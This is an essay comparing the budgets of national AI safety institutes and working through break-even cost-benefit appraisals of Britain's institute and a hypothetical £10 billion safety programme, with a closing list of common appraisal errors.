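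A government that cares about its allies' opinion has more reason to be seen funding AI safety than to spend much on it. Australia's record fits this. It announced its institute 18 months after its promise in Seoul, with a first-year budget of only A$3.5 million, according to Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson in *AI on a budget*.

Domestic politics may also have mattered. Dudley-Nicholson reports that the institute replaced a planned advisory body expected to develop mandatory rules for AI. An institute without legal powers let ministers respond to public concern without imposing anything on companies. Ministers didn't give this as their reason. A year later, after a serious incident, they changed course and planned a regulator.

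### Whether the payments are token

The next table compares the institutes' budgets with the size of each country. The figures use the budgets above, converted at $1.34 to the pound, C$1.40 to the US dollar and US$0.70 to the Australian dollar. They assume that Australia has 28 million people and a national income of $2 trillion.

| Country | Yearly budget in US dollars | Per resident | Per $1 million of national income |
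|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $80 million | $1.15 | $19 |
| Singapore | $7.7 million | $1.26 | $13 |
| Canada | $7.1 million | $0.17 | $2.90 |
| Australia | $5.2 million | $0.19 | $2.60 |
| United States | $11 million | $0.03 | $0.35 |

Canada and Australia look like the small allies in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, which pay something but less than their share. Relative to national income, each spends about a seventh as much on its institute as Britain does, and both receive help from the British institute. Senator David Pocock pressed Ayres on this gap at a parliamentary hearing, and Ayres replied that the Australian institute had "substantial investment" and would grow stronger over time.

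The other two rows don't fit the theory. The United States has by far the largest economy and most of the leading developers, yet it spends the smallest share of its income. This is partly because the American government also funds safety research through bodies such as DARPA, and American companies do a good deal of testing themselves. The comparison covers one budget line in five countries, so it can't show whether the United States is paying its share.

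Singapore has the smallest economy of the five but spends the second-largest share of GDP on its institute. Canada, Singapore and Australia each spend between $5 million and $8 million a year, although Canada's economy is about four times the size of Singapore's. These similar budgets are roughly what one would expect if each government were paying the minimum needed to run an institute. An institute needs some skilled testers and computers however few people it serves, so that minimum is a larger share of a smaller economy.

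The five budgets in the table total about $112 million, a token contribution to global safety. Weatherall points out that OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, or the same amount about every two days. A small budget can still make sense for a country that mainly wants advice for its own agencies and access to what its allies know. These national benefits help explain why countries fund institutes at all, despite the incentive to free-ride that keeps their contributions small.

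### Whether institutes change what developers do

The best evidence that institutes can be useful to developers comes from Britain and the United States. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the two countries' institutes had found weaknesses in its products, including ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes. OpenAI had an interest in appearing cooperative, but it described specific faults that outsiders had found. The American centre did this on a small budget, so a government doesn't always need £60 million a year to be useful to a developer, though the centre had the advantage of being in the same country as OpenAI.

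Institutes in countries without frontier developers have fewer results to show. Canada's institute has agreed to work with Cohere on research and testing, but Cohere is a Canadian company and does not build the most capable models. Charlton said Australia's institute was testing frontier models with technical partners within a month of opening, but gave no example of a developer changing a model as a result. OpenAI apologised to Australia for the Medicare breach and its slow response after Albanese, the prime minister, complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The apology is therefore better evidence of a prime minister's influence than of an institute's.

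The planned Australian law could give the institute much more influence by penalising companies that refuse its checks. The institute would also need people able to carry out those checks, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where they were in the government's plan. With about 30 staff, the institute would struggle to examine every new frontier model while also advising regulators and investigating incidents.

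How much a small state can demand of a developer depends on what its market is worth to that developer. If a developer earned $500 million a year in Australia, it would accept a rule requiring prompt reporting that cost it $20 million a year. But if Australia demanded extra testing that delayed a model's worldwide release and cost the developer $2 billion, the developer would do better to leave the country. Prompt reporting is cheap for the developer and valuable to Australians, so a small state acting alone can realistically demand it.

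A demand that would cost a developer more needs support from more countries. The nine governments that have signed the Paris Call have about 14% of the world's income, more than eight times Australia's share. If the developer's revenue scales with national income, a joint rule would put more than $4 billion a year at stake, and the developer would accept the $2 billion delay. An institute could help its government win the others' support by showing them that the test is worth requiring.

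## Checking a national appraisal, with a worked example

Break-even figures like those for the invented country are a standard check on an appraisal. The UK government's Green Book calls them switching values and tells officials to calculate them. The British AI Security Institute is a good worked example because its budget is public.

### The institute's break-even figure

DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million a year, enough to maintain its current operations, and the October Budget added £120 million in total. If the institute spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year.

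The United Kingdom had about 69.56 million people in June 2026, according to Press24's *Растот на населението во Велика Британија на најниско ниво од 1983 година* (2026), a Macedonian news report on provisional British statistics. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, values preventing a death at £2.264 million in 2025 prices. The Green Book refers officials instead to the transport department's figure, which is probably a little higher, so using HSE's figure makes the test slightly harder to pass.

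**Break-even cut in risk = £100 million ÷ (69.56 million × £2.264 million) = about 1 in 1.6 million**

The institute costs each resident £1.44 a year. It therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance that everyone in the country dies in a given year by 1 in 1.6 million. On its 2025/26 budget of £66 million, the required reduction would be 1 in 2.4 million. If it spent the whole £120 million in one year on top of its £60 million, the required reduction would be 1 in 875,000.

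Less favourable assumptions make the test only slightly harder. If a catastrophe would kill five in nine residents, the benefit arrives in ten years and the Treasury discounts it at 3%, the institute must cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 650,000 to pass. If AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, that cut is 1/650 of the annual risk.

### Why passing proves little

Supporters of almost any project can make it pass this test by choosing the size of the risk reduction. Suppose a department wants £100 million for a museum of AI safety and argues that it has a one-in-a-million chance of inspiring a discovery that saves everyone in the country. The museum is worth £157 million at that probability and passes, but at one in ten million it is worth only £16 million and fails. No experiment could show which probability is right. The museum might also inspire a visitor to build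 something dangerous, so it isn't even clear that it would reduce the risk.

The institute faces the same difficulty. If false reassurance from its tests led a developer to release a dangerous model, a rise in risk of 1 in 1.6 million would do £100 million of harm. The UK government requires officials to reduce their benefit estimates to allow for optimism, but halving an estimate achieves little if the original guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

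The published models differ by more than that. In Jones's baseline, where spending does very little to reduce the risk, the institute's £100 million would bring the country only about £1 million of benefit, using the less favourable assumptions about deaths and delay. If safety is as cheap as in the most hopeful case of the coalition illustration, the benefit would be about £870 million. Both calculations use the same population, value of life and discount rate. The ministry therefore needs evidence about how much the spending would reduce the risk, and refining the other inputs is no substitute.

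Officials could also avoid putting a money value on the benefit. The Green Book notes that officials typically assess defence proposals by comparing the costs of different ways to meet an objective, because the value of peace and security is hard to measure. Suppose the institute spends £20 million on testing and finds ten serious flaws that developers had missed, at a cost of £2 million each. If a private firm could find equally serious flaws for £1 million each, the ministry should hire the firm, even though the institute passes the break-even test.

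### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence would show what developers or governments did differently because of the institute. It could include:

- a serious flaw that the institute found, the developer had missed and the developer then fixed
- a release that a developer delayed or restricted because of a test result
- a safety method that developers adopted after a trial showed it worked better than their own
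- a warning that led a hospital, a bank or another government to repair a weakness
- a forecast of a dangerous ability that the institute recorded before the ability appeared

Counts of models tested or papers published are weaker evidence, because they measure how busy the institute is.

Even with good records, appraisers have to estimate how much the institute's work changes the risk. Suppose the institute finds 20 serious flaws in a year, developers fix them all, and they would have missed eight of them without its help. If each of those eight would have raised the yearly chance of everyone's death by 1 in 10 million, fixing them is worth £126 million, and the £100 million budget passes. If developers would have missed only two, the budget fails because the benefit is £31 million.

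How dangerous each flaw is will remain a matter of judgement, but the institute can measure how many flaws developers would have missed. Before showing each developer its results, the institute could ask for a sealed list of the flaws the developer already knows about. This would cost very little, and ministers would learn much more from it than from a count of tests.

### What the institute has documented

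In 2025, OpenAI fixed weaknesses that British and American testers had found. This is still the clearest case of flaws being found and fixed, but it is only weak evidence that catastrophic risk fell, because OpenAI's own staff might have found the weaknesses later, and nobody knows how likely anyone was to exploit them.

The institute has also influenced the British government. Speaking to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the institute's warning about losing control of AI and set out four principles, according to the transcript in Byrne. He wants people to keep control of AI at every level, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check developers' work, possibly from inside their laboratories, and AI to be used for good. He also wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, The Straits Times reports.

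The institute can't take all the credit for the new position, which Burnham said also came from conversations with leading laboratories and other heads of government. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about AI, points out that a report to Parliament a fortnight earlier had set out many of the same principles. Principles also don't reduce the risk until developers change what they do.

Outside money is another possible sign of success, and the UK government says Microsoft has joined OpenAI in supporting the institute's Alignment Project. A national appraisal can count a foreign company's money as a free addition to the research budget only if the company wouldn't have paid for similar research anyway. The contribution also isn't evidence that the research works.

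Developers control much of the evidence that would settle these questions. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of what an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate secrets, but ministers could ask for a confidential record of what each developer changed after a test. Without that, the institute's effect on risk is a matter of judgement. Its work so far is a reasonable basis for spending £1.44 per resident, but would be a poor basis for spending 100 times as much.

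### A £10 billion programme

A ten-year, £10 billion programme would cost £144 per resident. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme would need to cut the risk over the decade by 0.0063 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000, to break even before discounting. If the catastrophe would kill five in nine residents and the benefit is discounted at 3% a year for ten years, the programme would need to cut the risk by about 0.015 percentage points.

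The programme has to remove one part in 65 of a 1% risk, compared with one part in 650 for the institute, because it spends ten times as much each year. If the risk over the decade is only 0.1%, the programme has to remove about 15% of it, which is a lot to expect of one country. At this level of spending the test becomes a real constraint, because officials can reasonably ask which projects would remove that much of the risk. The best ideas may also need only the first few hundred million pounds.

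If the £10 billion programme achieved as much per pound as Shulman and Thornley's mostly pandemic-related package, it would cut the risk by about 0.017 points on their preferred guess and 0.003 on their cautious one. It would just pass the test on the first figure and clearly fail on the second. The same is true of the institute, unless its money does more good than the average pound in the package. That is plausible for a small body in a neglected field, but it is an assumption.

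In the table's central case, spending £10 billion cuts the risk by 0.02 points, a benefit worth £13.0 billion. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The calculation is not from a published study.

| Input | Least favourable | Central | Most favourable | Benefit, least to most favourable | Most ÷ least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.00015 points | 0.02 points | 0.1 points | £0.1 billion to £65 billion | about 670 |
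| Chance of death in a catastrophe | 10% | 5/9 | 100% | £2.3 billion to £23 billion | 10 |
| Value of preventing a death | £1.69 million | £2.26 million | £8.59 million | £9.7 billion to £49 billion | 5 |
| Delay before the benefit arrives | 50 years | 10 years | None | £4.4 billion to £17 billion | 4 |
| Discount rate over ten years | 7% | 3% | 1.5% | £8.9 billion to £15 billion | 1.7 |

The smallest cut in risk comes from Jones's baseline, and the largest removes a tenth of a 1% risk. The lowest value of life leaves out the quarter of HSE's figure that covers financial costs such as hospital treatment and legal fees, many of which wouldn't arise if everyone died. The highest is an academic estimate that The London Economic reported when the official value was about £1.8 million. The 50-year delay uses the lower rate that the Treasury's reviewers recommended for the years after year 30.

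The cut in risk affects the answer far more than any other input. With Jones's figure, the programme fails even if every other input takes its most favourable value, because the benefit is still only about £0.9 billion. The programme also passes only narrowly in the central case, since setting any single input to its least favourable value makes it fail. A ministry that can fund one more study should use it to find out how much safety work reduces risk.

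### Common errors

Some errors are much larger than the disagreements in the table, and a reader can find most of them with simple arithmetic.

An analyst may confuse a relative change in risk with an absolute one. In the central case, the programme removes 2% of a 1% risk, which is 0.02 percentage points. Entering 2 percentage points instead raises the benefit from £13 billion to £1.3 trillion. Here the mistake is easy to see because the claimed cut is larger than the whole risk. It would be harder to see if the risk were 10%, so an appraisal should give the probability of catastrophe with and without the programme.

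Putting global benefits in a national total has a similar effect. If the analyst multiplies by the world's 8.2 billion people, the benefit becomes £1.5 trillion. Dividing it by the number of residents reveals the error, because the result is about £22,000 per resident instead of the correct £187. At HSE's value, £22,000 is the value of cutting each resident's risk of death by almost a percentage point, about 50 times the programme's whole effect on the risk of catastrophe.

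Counting the risk of catastrophe twice usually makes a programme look worse. An appraisal does this if both its yearly probabilities and its discount rate allow for catastrophe. HM Treasury's old 3.5% rate already includes such an allowance, so an analyst who uses it and also lowers each future year's benefits because a catastrophe might come first could undervalue benefits 50 years away by almost 40%. Double counting can also inflate the benefit. HSE's value of a death already includes lost output, so an analyst shouldn't add the income the dead would have earned.

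An appraisal can justify too large a budget if it uses the average benefit per pound instead of the benefit from the next pound. Suppose the institute would cut the yearly risk by 1 in a million on £60 million and by 1 in 900,000 on £100 million. The larger budget passes as a whole because it brings £175 million of benefit. But the extra £40 million adds only about £17 million of benefit, so ministers should not have approved it. An appraisal that assumes the same benefit per pound at every budget size probably contains this error.

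An official might also count by-products that companies would have supplied anyway, such as repairs developers would have made to keep their customers. The Green Book requires a description of "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the proposal. A reviewer can find this error by checking whether that description leaves out what developers would do.

An appraisal can also leave out the loss to Britain from helping a rival. Suppose the £10 billion programme includes compulsory delays that raise a hostile state's chance of dominance by 0.1 percentage points. If that state's dominance would be a fifth as bad as the death of everyone in Britain, the expected loss is about £23 billion after discounting over ten years, which more than cancels the £13 billion benefit. A reader should check that every appraisal has an entry for this loss, even if the analyst puts it at zero.
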